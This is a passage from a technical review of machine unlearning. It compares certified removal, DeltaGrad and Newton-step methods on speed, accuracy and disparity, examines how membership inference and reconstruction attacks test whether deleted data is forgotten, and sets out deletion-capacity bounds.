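DeltaGrad was slower than retraining on covtype and HIGGS. It was 1.3 times as fast as retraining on the cats and ships data with a T₀ of 50, and 1.1 times as fast on epsilon.

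The work of building the Hessian explains most of the pattern for Influence. With n records and d features, that work is proportional to d²n, while retraining for E epochs takes work proportional to dnE. The advantage of a Newton step should therefore grow with E/d, the number of epochs per feature. This ratio is 3.7 for covtype and 0.03 for epsilon. The table lists the datasets from the highest ratio to the lowest, and the speed-ups for Influence fall in the same order.

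Fisher is much slower than Influence when there are many features, mainly because its noise requires computing F^(−1/4). For the cat and ship model, which has 3,072 features, this took so long that retraining was quicker.

DeltaGrad never builds a Hessian, but it has to replay the whole training run, which takes about 200,000 steps on covtype. Each step uses a batch of 512 records with 54 features, so computing the exact gradient takes little work and estimating it saves little or nothing. Wu and colleagues used batches of 10,200 records on the same dataset, where an exact gradient takes much more work, and DeltaGrad was up to twice as fast as retraining.

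DeltaGrad does better with many features and no noise. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* reports noise-free speed-ups of 2.9 on the cats and ships and 2.5 on epsilon, with a disparity similar to the other methods'. The two Newton methods reached speed-ups of about 5 on the cats and ships and 1.8 on epsilon when they removed everything at once, but only 1.03 and 0.35 when they split the deletions into eight groups. DeltaGrad was therefore the fastest of the three on epsilon.

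The large speed-ups for the Newton methods also depend on a slow retraining baseline. DeltaGrad does not support optimizers that use momentum, and its errors grew when the learning rate went above 1. The Newton methods need models trained to convergence. To meet both requirements, the study trained every model by plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 1, for up to 1,000 epochs. An operator with a faster optimizer would retrain in less time and gain less from a Newton step. But faster retraining would be unlikely to reverse the ranking on covtype, where Influence was about 200 times as fast as retraining and DeltaGrad was slower than retraining.

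Deleting records from a linear model does not require computing the Hessian. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) cites a 2021 method by Izzo and colleagues whose deletion time grows in proportion to the number of features, regardless of the number of training records. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis did not test this method.

### Accuracy and closeness to the retrained model

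With σ at 1, Influence and Fisher lost little test accuracy. Influence lost 1.17% on the cats and ships and 1.2% on epsilon, while Fisher lost 1.16% and 0.3%. DeltaGrad lost more than either on every dataset.

Fisher had the best combination of accuracy loss and disparity, also at a σ of about 1. Its accuracy loss was at most 1.7%, and its disparity was 15% on one dataset and 3% or less on the other five. A disparity of 15% means that if the retrained model classifies half of the deleted records correctly, the updated model classifies either 68% or 37% of them correctly.

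Influence kept its test accuracy until σ reached about 10, but it also needed a σ that high to reduce its disparity. At the highest setting, σ = 100, Influence kept about 68% of a noise-free model's accuracy on MNIST, Fisher kept about 43%, and DeltaGrad kept about 12%, which is close to guessing among ten digits.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis conclude that Fisher came closest to the retrained model overall and that Influence was the fastest, with good accuracy but a larger disparity. They call DeltaGrad stable but weaker on all three measures. They attribute its accuracy loss to noise that ignores curvature and so removes useful information indiscriminately. Doikov and Koloskova's 2026 method also shapes its noise, adding Gaussian noise whose strength depends on the direction.

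### The same σ does not mean the same noise

The shape of the noise is only part of the explanation, because a σ of 1 adds very different amounts of noise in the three methods. Influence divides its random term by the number of records n, and in a direction with curvature h the term typically moves the parameters by σ/(nh). With 500,000 records, roughly the size of covtype, and a curvature of 0.01, that is 0.0002. DeltaGrad's noise moves them by 1, 5,000 times as far. DeltaGrad would probably lose more accuracy under these conditions even if its replay were perfect.

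*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* reports that Fisher's noise moved the parameters less than DeltaGrad's did, although by the published formula it should be at least 1.4 times as strong in every direction. That figure follows from the study's scaling of all inputs to a length of at most 1, which keeps the average curvature of a logistic regression at or below about 0.25. The code may use a Hessian summed over the records instead of averaged, which would make the noise much weaker. If so, Fisher's advantage over DeltaGrad comes partly from having less noise.

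A σ of 1 is also roughly 80 times the noise scale that Wu and colleagues' optional noise step might need for an ε of 1 on MNIST, which is about 0.012. A fairer test would fix ε and δ, add the noise each method needs to meet them, and compare the resulting accuracy. The study does not report ε or δ for any method.

The large deletions also put DeltaGrad at a disadvantage, because its theorem assumes that the deleted share is very small, and the main comparison deletes between 7.5% and 37.5% of each dataset. The batches of 512 or 1,024 records are also small for its proof, whose error bound includes a B^(−1/4) term, where B is the batch size. This term is 0.21 for a batch of 512, twice its value for the batches that Wu and colleagues used.

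Linear models suit Newton steps unusually well because the Hessian is small and the penalty on large weights makes it invertible. For the ten MNIST digits, the study trains ten separate two-way classifiers, each with its own 784 × 784 Hessian. A single joint model would need a matrix with ten times as many entries as those ten combined. DeltaGrad's main advantage is that it works for many kinds of model trained by gradient descent, which doesn't help it in a test limited to linear models.

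### What accuracy on the deleted data can miss

Both versions of the study have "certifiable" in the title, but the accuracy disparity is a measurement, not a proof. It can be zero even when the two models differ a great deal. If an operator deletes 1,000 records and the updated and retrained models each classify 600 of them correctly, the disparity is zero even if they get different records right. Even when the predictions match closely, the parameters can reveal the deleted record, as in Guo and colleagues' regression example.

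With random deletions, the measure can barely distinguish forgetting from doing nothing, because a linear model trained on a lot of data is about as accurate on its training records as on new ones. The measure is more useful with targeted deletions, because a retrained model does worse on a class that has lost most of its records. But it then shows whether the model has adjusted to losing most of a class, not whether it has forgotten a particular person's record.

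Noise can also lower the disparity without specifically removing the deleted data's influence. The study adds equally strong noise to the retrained model, so with enough noise both models guess at random and the disparity disappears.

Mercuri and colleagues accept that empirical results can usefully supplement a guarantee, but argue that they are not enough alone when privacy is at stake. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) similarly notes that certified removal protects against someone who can see the parameters, but researchers usually evaluate unlearning using membership inference attacks without access to them.

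### A rule for deciding when to retrain

An operator cannot measure the disparity in everyday use, because that would require the retrained model. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis propose estimating it from test accuracy:

estimated disparity = c × (difference between the test accuracies of the original and updated models)

Before the first deletion request, the operator runs a trial to find c. The operator deletes a large share of the data, for instance 45%, updates one model and retrains another, then divides the measured disparity by the difference in test accuracy to get c. If a trial produced a disparity of 6% and a difference of 2%, c would be 3. With a limit of 1% on the disparity, the operator would then retrain once the difference in test accuracy passed 0.33%.

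The rule assumes that the disparity and the difference in test accuracy grow together. For targeted deletions with the Fisher method, their correlation was at least 0.88 on five datasets but only 0.48 on HIGGS. The next table shows the average amount by which the true disparity exceeded the limit, as a percentage of the limit.

| Dataset | Limit on disparity | Random deletions | Targeted deletions, outliers first |
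|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 1% | 0% | 29% |
| Epsilon | 1% | 0.01% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, cats and ships | 1% | 0.2% | 44% |
| HIGGS | 10% | 0% | 87% |

To allow for such errors, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis recommend setting the rule to half the disparity the operator will accept. Halving would not always be enough, because when they deleted random records from a single class of HIGGS, the true disparity exceeded a 10% limit by an average of 109%, which takes it past 20%.

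The rule saved time in their tests, with fewer retrainings for random deletions than for targeted ones. However, it fails if the operator leaves the model unchanged, because test accuracy then stays the same, the estimated disparity stays at zero, and the rule never triggers retraining. Guo and colleagues' removal budget avoids this problem because it does not depend on test accuracy.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

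Nobody seems to have repeated the study in 2025 or 2026, or published another test of DeltaGrad and certified removal on the same data. The closest work is *Learning to Unlearn*, which compares DeltaGrad with retraining, SISA and a new method on seven datasets but includes no certified method.

The logistic regression tests each deleted a single record. DeltaGrad was about 2.2 times as fast as retraining on Magic, a dataset with 19,020 records and 10 features, and about 8.2 times as fast on HIGGS. SISA was about 4.2 and 8.5 times as fast as retraining on the same datasets. DeltaGrad was also less accurate than the new method on all seven datasets, while retraining and SISA roughly matched the new method's accuracy. Deleting one record should hardly affect accuracy, so DeltaGrad's lower accuracy probably comes from how the researchers set it up.

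Three groups have timed DeltaGrad on HIGGS with logistic regression. Wu and colleagues found it up to 1.8 times as fast as retraining, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found it slower than retraining, and *Learning to Unlearn* reports that it is about 8 times as fast. These results differ so much that the batch size, the number of deletions and the code probably matter as much as the algorithm.

Other recent work compares certified methods with retraining and with each other. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that its fastest Newton updates took about a fifth as long as retraining with 1,000 records, and less than a fiftieth as long with 128,000.

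*Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It gives every certified method the same privacy setting and as much computation as 10 epochs of retraining, then compares their excess loss, which is the gap between each model's loss and the best achievable. On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, the paper's own method had lower excess loss than the other certified methods and retraining with the same computation when 10% or less of the data was deleted. But the noise in this test depended on how far a deletion can move the model. That distance is intractable to compute in most experiments, so the researchers measured it directly and gave the result to every method that needed it.

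## Whether resisting an attack shows that data has been forgotten

Accuracy and speed do not show how much an outsider could learn about a deleted record. Graves and colleagues test for this leakage by attacking the updated model, while Guo and colleagues require a proof that it is limited.

The case for testing forgetting with attacks is largely practical. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) points out that the unlearning methods usable on large neural networks lack theoretical guarantees, so researchers judge them by membership inference attacks. An attack can be run on any model that returns predictions, and Graves and colleagues argue that it tests directly for harm. It can also find leaks that accuracy misses, as it did in the relabelled networks that no longer recognised rockets.

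A successful attack proves that the model leaks at least that much, but a failed one sets no limit on what a better attack could achieve. A certificate does set a limit. With an ε of 1, an attack with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most about 2.7% of the removed records. If the best known attack identifies 1.5% of them at that rate, the true risk is between 1.5% and 2.7% with the certificate, and between 1.5% and 100% without it.

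### One rule for all records, or one for each

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) defines a population-level attack as one that applies the same rule to every record. The simplest such rule is a single threshold on the loss, which works badly when some records are much easier than others. For example, a model may be more confident about a clear photograph of a ship that it never trained on than about a blurred one that it did train on.

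A per-example attack uses a separate standard for each record. The best known is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. To test one photograph, the attacker trains many shadow models, some with the photograph and some without it, and records each model's confidence p in the correct label. LiRA converts p to a score, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the photograph and another to the scores of those that did not. The ratio of the two densities at the target model's score measures how strongly that score indicates that the target model trained on the photograph.

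For example, suppose all the distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

| Photograph | Average score if trained on it | Average score if not | Target model's score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred ship | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Clear ship | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.22 |

A single threshold would make the clear ship look like the likelier member, because its score of 6 is higher than the blurred ship's 3. LiRA instead ranks the blurred ship as likelier, because 3 is unusually high for a blurred ship that the model has never seen, while 6 is low even for a clear ship it has never seen.

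After a deletion, the tester needs a different comparison, between shadow models that trained on the record and then unlearned it and shadow models that never had it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues adapted LiRA in this way in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2025). They also briefly tried to sort records into deleted, retained and unseen. According to Fu and colleagues, the retained records were easy to pick out, but the updated model's scores alone did not separate deleted records from unseen ones.

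RMIA, a per-example attack from 2024, needs fewer shadow models. It divides a record's probability under the target model by its probability under the shadow models, then compares that ratio with the ratios for other records from the population.

These attacks can take an enormous amount of computation. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024), by Grimes, Abidi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes one for which an earlier group trained 256 shadow models and ran the unlearning method 10,000 times on each, or over 2.5 million runs for every method tested. When the full version of LiRA would take too much computation, Grimes and colleagues recommend a weaker version that needs only one unlearning run. In *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues object that the strongest attacks can take more computation than retraining the model, which unlearning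 is supposed to avoid.

### What an average can hide

Suppose an operator deletes 1,000 records, and an attack identifies 20 of them with certainty but reveals nothing about the other 980. A tester runs the attack on the deleted records and on 1,000 records from outside the training data. It flags only the 20, so it correctly classifies 2% of the deleted records and 100% of the outside records. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is 51%.

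An attack that flags 51% of the deleted records and 49% of the outside ones also has a balanced accuracy of 51%. It reveals very little about any one person, whereas the first attack fully exposes 20 people.

The first attack never flags an outside record. The definition of certified removal allows such an attack to catch at most a share δ of the removed records, so catching 2% of them would break any certificate with a δ below 0.02, whatever its ε. Guo and colleagues mostly use a δ of 0.0001. The second attack, by contrast, is compatible with an ε as low as 0.04.

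Real attacks show the same difference. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, from which no data had been deleted. Quantile MIA, which predicts a suitable threshold for each record, had a balanced accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 75.3% for RMIA. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, RMIA found 9.4% of the training images and Quantile MIA found only 0.24%. A tester who chose the attack with the higher balanced accuracy would have missed most of the images at greatest risk.

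The figures also depend on what the attacker knows. For those results, Chen and colleagues chose each attack's threshold using the true membership labels, which a real attacker would not have. When they set the thresholds with shadow models instead, LiRA's balanced accuracy fell from 74.2% to 67.5%, while RMIA's fell by only one point.

### How reliable the tests are

Grimes and colleagues reviewed the literature on unlearning and found that the most common attack was a logistic regression that uses only the loss. Researchers almost always reported its accuracy or recall, which are both averages. When Grimes and colleagues ran their own tests on image models, methods that resisted this attack did not necessarily resist stronger ones. The paper does not give scores for individual methods.

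In an experiment with repeated deletions, they chose each method's settings partly to bring an attack's accuracy close to 50%. This is a sensible way to tune a method, but it makes passing the same attack weaker evidence of forgetting, because the settings may work only against that attack.

Even a basic attack can show that a method has failed. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested three unlearning methods on twelve models, covering four datasets and three levels of complexity. They deliberately overtrained the models until accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on the training data than on test data, which makes membership easier to detect. Then they deleted 20% of the training data and ran a population-level attack after every epoch of unlearning. The attack had to tell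 deleted records from unseen ones, so its accuracy on a retrained model should be about 50%.

The simplest method, negative gradient, changes the parameters to raise the loss on the deleted data. On a small fully connected network for CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack's accuracy only from 82.8% to 77%. On the same network, a more elaborate method called SCRUB lowered the attack's accuracy to nearly 55%. A third method, SFTC, lowered it to about 46%, which is worse than guessing and so is also a leak.

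The result also depended on when the operator stopped. On a small network that estimates age from photographs of faces, the attack's accuracy on the deleted data fell from 90% to 75% after 22 epochs of negative gradient and to 48% after 29. By then the attack had also become much less accurate on the retained data, and Tsiolakis and colleagues suspect that the method had damaged the model's predictions. An operator who looked only at the attack on deleted data would still have chosen the network trained for 29 epochs.

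Low attack accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting if the attack could not have detected the data in the first place. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on models whose history they knew, deleting 500 random records, retraining from scratch, and measuring how well each attack ranked retained records above deleted ones. They allowed one shadow model per attack, a realistic limit for an operator who wants to save computation. The table gives the area under the curve, where 50% matches random guessing. Every attack except the first also used the original model.

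| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Purchase records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only, no shadow model | 63.2% | 80.5% | 52.1% |
| LiRA | 63.4% | 87.9% | 54.4% |
| RMIA | 64.1% | 87.4% | 57.2% |
| IAM, Wang and colleagues' own method | 67.1% | 90.9% | 60.5% |

On the purchase records, the loss-only attack could barely distinguish training records from others. If an operator left those 500 records in the model and ran this attack, the deletion would probably appear to have worked. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the models generalise. The purchase model was 95% accurate on test data, so it treated records much the same whether or not it had trained on them. The CIFAR-100 model was only 72% accurate on test data, which made its training records stand out.

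Approximate methods may also leave a record partly forgotten, while membership attacks are designed to give a yes-or-no answer. To simulate the stages in between, Wang and colleagues took models that had never seen the data, trained them on it, and saved 20 checkpoints. They scored each checkpoint's membership by its position, so the tenth got 10/20, and measured how well each attack's scores followed this order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.48 for IAM, 0.25 for LiRA and −0.36 for RMIA, so RMIA's scores tended to fall as membership rose. The checkpoints are an imperfect stand-in, because a model that has half learned a record may not resemble one that has half forgotten it. All the records in a checkpoint also get the same membership score, though models learn some records sooner than others.

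Chen and colleagues tested whether attacks can detect a genuine deletion. They removed a random 5% of the CIFAR-100 training images and retrained the network. The removed images were in the original network's training data but not in the retrained network's, so a reliable attack should classify them as members for the original and non-members for the retrained one.

| Attack | Correctly called members of the original network | Correctly called non-members after retraining |
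|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 97.4% | 30.5% |
| RMIA | 78.9% | 75.8% |
| Quantile MIA | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| BlindMI, one-class version | 100% | 76.6% |

In this test, LiRA wrongly classified about 70% of the images as training data for a network that had never seen them. An audit using LiRA could therefore reject a perfect deletion as well as accept a bad one. The test understates what LiRA can do, because Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models and LiRA normally uses more than a hundred, but few operators could afford to train that many. BlindMI, which did best here, classifies records in groups by their distance from known non-members.

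The choice of attack can also change which unlearning method looks better. Chen and colleagues compared two recent methods, SalUn and SFR-on. They trained each attack to separate retained images from test images on a retrained network, then applied it to the two updated networks. They judged a method better if the attack's accuracy on its network was closer to the attack's accuracy on the retrained network. With most of the strongest attacks, SFR-on did better when the researchers deleted one class or a random 5% or 10% of the data, and SalUn did better when they deleted half. Other attacks sometimes reversed the order.

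### A model can pass while still training on the deleted data

*AMUN* illustrates how little resisting an attack may prove. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues observe that a retrained network is about as confident on the deleted images as on test images, and less confident than on its training images. They try to reproduce that pattern. For each deleted image, they look for the smallest change that makes the network mislabel it, then fine-tune the network on the altered image with the wrong label. Because the altered image is so close to the original, this lowers the network's confidence on the original without much effect elsewhere.

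After they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 this way, even state-of-the-art attacks did no better than guessing, which is an excellent result by the standard that Graves and colleagues proposed. But the fine-tuning data also includes the deleted images with their correct labels. The final parameters still depend on these images because the operator trains on them again to make them look forgotten.

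Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the deletion. The method may be good enough to stop outsiders from finding out who was in the data, but it is not good enough if the records must have no further influence on the model. The attacks use the network's confidence, which the method was built to correct, and an attack that examines the parameters might produce a different result.

A model can also appear to forget without any change to its parameters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2 7B, on BBC news articles. To make it appear to forget some of them, they put an instruction before each one telling the model to respond as if it did not know the article. LiRA's average score for these articles was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.18 it gave for articles that a retrained model had not been trained on. LiRA also gave low scores to the retained articles,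 so the instruction had only made the attack unreliable. IAM still detected the supposedly forgotten articles, giving them an average score of 0.90.

### Modern attacks on the three methods

No published study seems to have used LiRA or RMIA on DeltaGrad, the subtraction of stored updates, or certified removal. Wang and colleagues describe amnesiac unlearning and certified removal but test seven other methods. Grimes and colleagues test random relabelling from *Amnesiac Machine Learning* but report only its test accuracy. The evidence on these methods therefore consists of the 2020 recall figures and later tests with simpler attacks.

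The closest results are for related methods. Like relabelling, SalUn gives deleted records wrong labels, but it changes only selected parameters. Chen and colleagues' comparison is therefore somewhat relevant to relabelling, but not to subtraction, which works quite differently.

New tests would serve a different purpose for each method. For subtraction, they could show whether fine-tuning removes the traces or only restores accuracy. For DeltaGrad, an attack on the predictions would probably find nothing, because the parameters are so close to the retrained ones. Testing Guo and colleagues' objection that a tiny difference can reveal a record would require an attack on the parameters themselves. For certified removal, an attack can check the implementation. If its success exceeded the limit set by ε and δ, the proof, the code or an assumption about the data would have to be wrong.

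### Comparing the models from before and after

All the attacks so far target the updated model, though the tester sometimes uses the original as well. An outsider may also have access to both, because people download models, save their outputs, or query them before and after a deletion to check whether the operator has complied. Graves and colleagues assume that the attacker has no earlier version.

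In the four-number example, both models are averages, 4 before the deletion and 2 after retraining. An attacker who knows that the data shrank from four numbers to three can compute:

deleted number = 4 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 10

The leak comes from the change that the deletion request caused between the two models. The attacker does not need to know any of the retained numbers. The operator made no mistake, since the second model is exactly the retrained one.

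*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021) introduced an attack of this kind for classifiers. The attacker trains shadow models, deletes records from them, and feeds the predictions from before and after into a classifier that learns to recognise deleted records. Grimes and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a person can end up with less privacy than if they had never asked for deletion. Comparing the predictions often revealed more than an ordinary attack, and more after full retraining than after approximate unlearning, because an imperfect deletion changes the model less.

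### Reconstructing a deleted record

Attackers can sometimes recover the deleted record itself. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 papers in which attackers partly reconstructed deleted data. One of them, by Bertran and colleagues, is subtitled *Simple Models are Vulnerable*, a description that would cover linear regression.

Deleting a record from a least-squares regression moves the parameters by H⁻¹Δ, the Newton step that Guo and colleagues use. An attacker can reverse the step by multiplying the change in the parameters by H, the Hessian of the retained data:

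H · (new parameters − old parameters) = Δ

Δ is the gradient of the deleted record's loss at the old parameters. For a record with input x and target y, Δ is 2 × (old prediction − y) × x, which is a multiple of x. If the model has an intercept, the first entry of x is always 1, so the first entry of Δ gives the scale factor.

Suppose an operator fits a straight line to four points, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7). The line has an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 2.2. After the operator deletes the last point and retrains, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. The parameters have therefore changed by 0.8 and −1.2. The Hessian of the three retained points has the rows (6, 6) and (6, 10), so the multiplication gives:

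Δ = (6 × 0.8 − 6 × 1.2, 6 × 0.8 − 10 × 1.2) = (−2.4, −7.2)

The attacker divides the second entry by the first to get 3, the deleted input. The first entry is twice the gap between the old prediction and the target. The old line predicts 5.8 at x = 3, so the target was 5.8 + 1.2 = 7, and the attacker has recovered the whole record.

The Hessian of a least-squares regression depends only on the inputs, so an attacker with similar data could estimate it and reconstruct a deleted record approximately. Reconstruction is harder when several records are deleted together, because the attacker can see only their combined effect. If the operator removed both the 3 and the 10 from the four numbers, an attacker could work out from the two averages that the deleted numbers add up to 13, but not what each one was.

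### What a deletion reveals about people who stay

The change between two models also reveals information about the retained data. Xue and colleagues consider an attacker who asks for the deletion of 5% of the training data, then queries the models from before and after the deletion to find out which other records were used for training. A network has memorised its retained records, so its confidence on them stays high after retraining. Its confidence on unseen records shifts more, because it has to generalise to them from slightly different data. The attacker measures the change in confidence for a record and uses shadow models to judge whether it is more typical of retained or unseen records.

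The table gives the attack's balanced accuracy after full retraining. The first two columns of figures are for the same method applied to a single model's confidence.

| Dataset and network | Original model only | Retrained model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, AllCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
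| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The CIFAR-10 result for ResNet18 may exaggerate the danger. Retraining lowered that network's accuracy on unseen images from 81% to 67%, far more than expected from removing a random 5% of the data, and such a large drop makes unseen images easier to spot. But on SVHN, the same kind of network lost less than one point of accuracy, and having both models still raised the attack's accuracy by about 12 points. Some of this gain might come from having two separately trained models, even if both had trained on the same data.

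Fu and colleagues train a classifier to sort records into deleted, retained and unseen, based on the probability the two models each assign to the correct label. For a ResNet-18 retrained from scratch, the overall score was 92.5% on TinyImageNet, 80% on CIFAR-100 and 59% on CINIC-10. Guessing would score about 33%. The attack also worked on SISA, the exact method that retrains only part of the model, scoring 95.6% on TinyImageNet.

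They also report that retained records became easier to identify from one model alone. An older attack correctly flagged 72% of the retained TinyImageNet images as members before the deletion and at least 83% after full retraining. These figures are weaker evidence than the three-way scores because they give recall on retained images without the false positive rate. Recall would also have risen if the attack had flagged more images overall, whether or not they were members.

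Earlier work had found a similar effect for individual records. Carlini and colleagues used LiRA to find the training records most exposed to attack, removed them, and retrained. Some records that had been safe then became exposed. They called this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records reveals another. Deleting some people's data can therefore reduce the privacy of people who never requested deletion.

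### What a certificate covers

A certificate protects only against an attacker who sees the updated model but not the original. In the four-number example, retraining meets the strictest possible certificate, with an ε of 0, but an attacker with both models still recovers the 10.

The random term that Guo and colleagues add to the loss does not help against this attacker. With a random term b, training on all four numbers ends at 4 − b/8. Removal keeps the same b and ends at 2 − b/6. The attacker's calculation then gives:

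4 × (4 − b/8) − 3 × (2 − b/6) = 16 − b/2 − 6 + b/2 = 10

The noise cancels out, however large it is. The same problem affects the logistic regressions that Guo and colleagues tested. Their update is H⁻¹Δ, so an attacker who has both models and knows H can work out Δ exactly. If the operator instead retrains with a new random term, the noise doesn't cancel. With a σ of 1, the attacker's answer would typically be off by about 0.7.

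Fresh noise on each released model, as in the optional step for DeltaGrad, does not cancel out either, but it may be too small to help. The operator adds enough noise to hide the error left by the removal, and that error is much smaller than the record's whole influence. With independent Laplace noise of scale 0.01 on both averages, the attacker would still usually get within about 0.1 of the right answer.

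Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a record even from both the original and retrained models. If the original training satisfies it with some ε and the operator then retrains without the record, the second model adds no information about that record, so the limit for the two models together is still ε. A retained record contributes to both models, so its limit is 2ε.

Differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. When Xue and colleagues trained with it, their attack fell to between 51% and 53% after retraining, but the models lost 33 to 43 points of accuracy. Fu and colleagues found that on a small CIFAR-10 network, differential privacy with an ε of 5 reduced their three-way attack from 63% to 35%, close to guessing, while test accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the attack to 44% and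 left test accuracy at 63%. They consider dropout the best compromise of the defences they tried, but unlike differential privacy, it gives no guarantee against other attacks.

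## What a certificate costs as models grow and deletions accumulate

Certified removal adds noise to every parameter, so the noise's total effect grows with the number of features. Further deletions can also add to the error that the noise has to mask. Guo and colleagues' removal budget limits this error, but not how badly the updated model predicts new data.

### Deletion capacity

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) try to provide such a limit in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. They measure how well the updated model predicts new records from the same source, whereas earlier work on certified removal measured how well it fits the retained data. They use coin flips to illustrate the difference.

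Suppose the data are 1,000 flips of a fair coin, with 500 ones and 500 zeros, and the model is a single number w with squared error as its loss. The best w for future flips is 0.5. If 200 people who contributed ones ask for deletion, the mean of the retained data is 300/800, or 0.375. Retraining gives exactly this value, so the deletion is perfect by the usual standard. But the expected squared error on a new flip rises by 0.125², or about 0.016.

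Deletion capacity is the largest number of records an operator can remove, whichever they are, while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable. For these 1,000 flips, the capacity is 166, because deleting 167 ones would bring w just below 0.4. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some losses, no unlearning method can have a capacity above a fixed fraction of the data, even if the operator still has all the retained records.

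The definition covers the worst possible set of deletions, which is relevant in practice because people can coordinate their requests. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a guild of romance authors that votes for all its members to withdraw their novels. In their image-classification experiments, they chose deletions by Shapley value, an estimate of how much each record contributes to the model's performance. These deletions were clearly more damaging than random ones.

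### The bound for convex losses

Sekhari and colleagues' method takes a Newton step, like Guo and colleagues', but adds Gaussian noise to the parameters afterward. Training involves no noise, so the original model keeps its full accuracy. The operator stores the Hessian and can discard the training data. With 10,000 features, the Hessian fills 400 MB, while a million records of that length would fill 40 GB. People who ask for deletion supply their own records, and the operator subtracts those records' contributions from the Hessian before taking the step.

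With n records and d features, this method's capacity is at least:

c · n · √ε / (d · log(1/δ))^(1/4)

The constant c depends on the loss. The standard guarantee for a differentially private model, which the operator leaves unchanged after a deletion, is roughly:

n · ε / √(d · log(e^ε/δ))

The two formulas differ because the noise has to mask different quantities. With the Newton step, it masks only the remaining distance to the retrained parameters, which after m deletions is at most proportional to (m/n)². The total length of the noise is about √d times its size in each direction, so the loss rises by roughly √d · (m/n)², which stays constant if m grows like n/d^(1/4). Under differential privacy, the noise has to mask the records' whole influence, which is proportional to m/n, so m can grow only like n/√d.

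The table uses a million records and 10,000 features and leaves out the constants and logarithms.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step plus noise | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| Differential privacy | 10,000 | 1,000 |

These figures compare the methods but do not tell an operator how many deletions are safe, because the constants can be severe. Sekhari and colleagues' bound on the error of the step is:

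distance from the retrained parameters ≤ 2ML²m² / (λ³n²)

For a logistic regression, reasonable values are 1 for L, the largest gradient of any record; 0.1 for M, how quickly the curvature can change; and 0.01 for λ, the smallest curvature. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.0001, the noise could raise the loss by 0.0087 after ten deletions and by more than 0.01 after eleven, so the guaranteed capacity is about ten records out of a million. By the same calculation, noise that hid even one record's whole influence could raise the loss by 0.087, so the simplest form of differential privacy could not guarantee a single deletion. These are worst-case bounds, so the true capacities are probably much larger.

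The bound also assumes that all the requests arrive together. Sekhari and colleagues leave requests that arrive over time to future work.

### Gradient steps and a long stream of requests

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) had already handled a stream of requests by making continued training certifiable, without needing a Hessian. After each deletion, the operator starts from the current parameters, takes some gradient steps on the retained data, and adds Gaussian noise to the copy that users will see.

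For a strongly convex loss, Neel and colleagues calculate how far short of the retrained model continued training can stop, so that the noise can hide the gap. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most this factor, where M is now the largest curvature and μ the smallest:

(M − μ) / (M + μ)

Deleting one of n records moves the minimum by at most 2L/(μn), taken here as one unit of distance. If the operator takes enough steps after each deletion to cut the model's distance from the new minimum by 90%, a model that starts at the exact minimum is at most 0.1 units away after the first deletion. The second deletion can increase this to 1.1, which the steps cut to 0.11. After the third it is at most 0.111, and it stays below 0.112 however many deletions follow. In Guo and colleagues' method, the error bounds instead add up with each deletion.

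The steps still take a lot of computation. If the curvature of a logistic regression lies between 0.01 and 0.26, each step multiplies the distance by 0.926, so cutting it to a tenth takes 30 passes through the data. With a million records, 10,000 features and an ε of 1, retraining to the same accuracy would take roughly 150 passes, about five times as many. The number of passes saved grows only with the logarithm of n.

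Accuracy drops much more if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, because the operator then has to add a penalty on large weights, which pulls the model away from the best fit. For the same n and d, and ignoring constant factors, Neel and colleagues' bound on the excess training loss rises from about 0.00000001 to 0.025.

In the basic version, each update starts from the noiseless parameters, which the operator has to keep secret because they still contain traces of deleted records. A stricter version starts from the noisy published parameters and needs no secret copy, but the number of steps grows slowly as requests accumulate.

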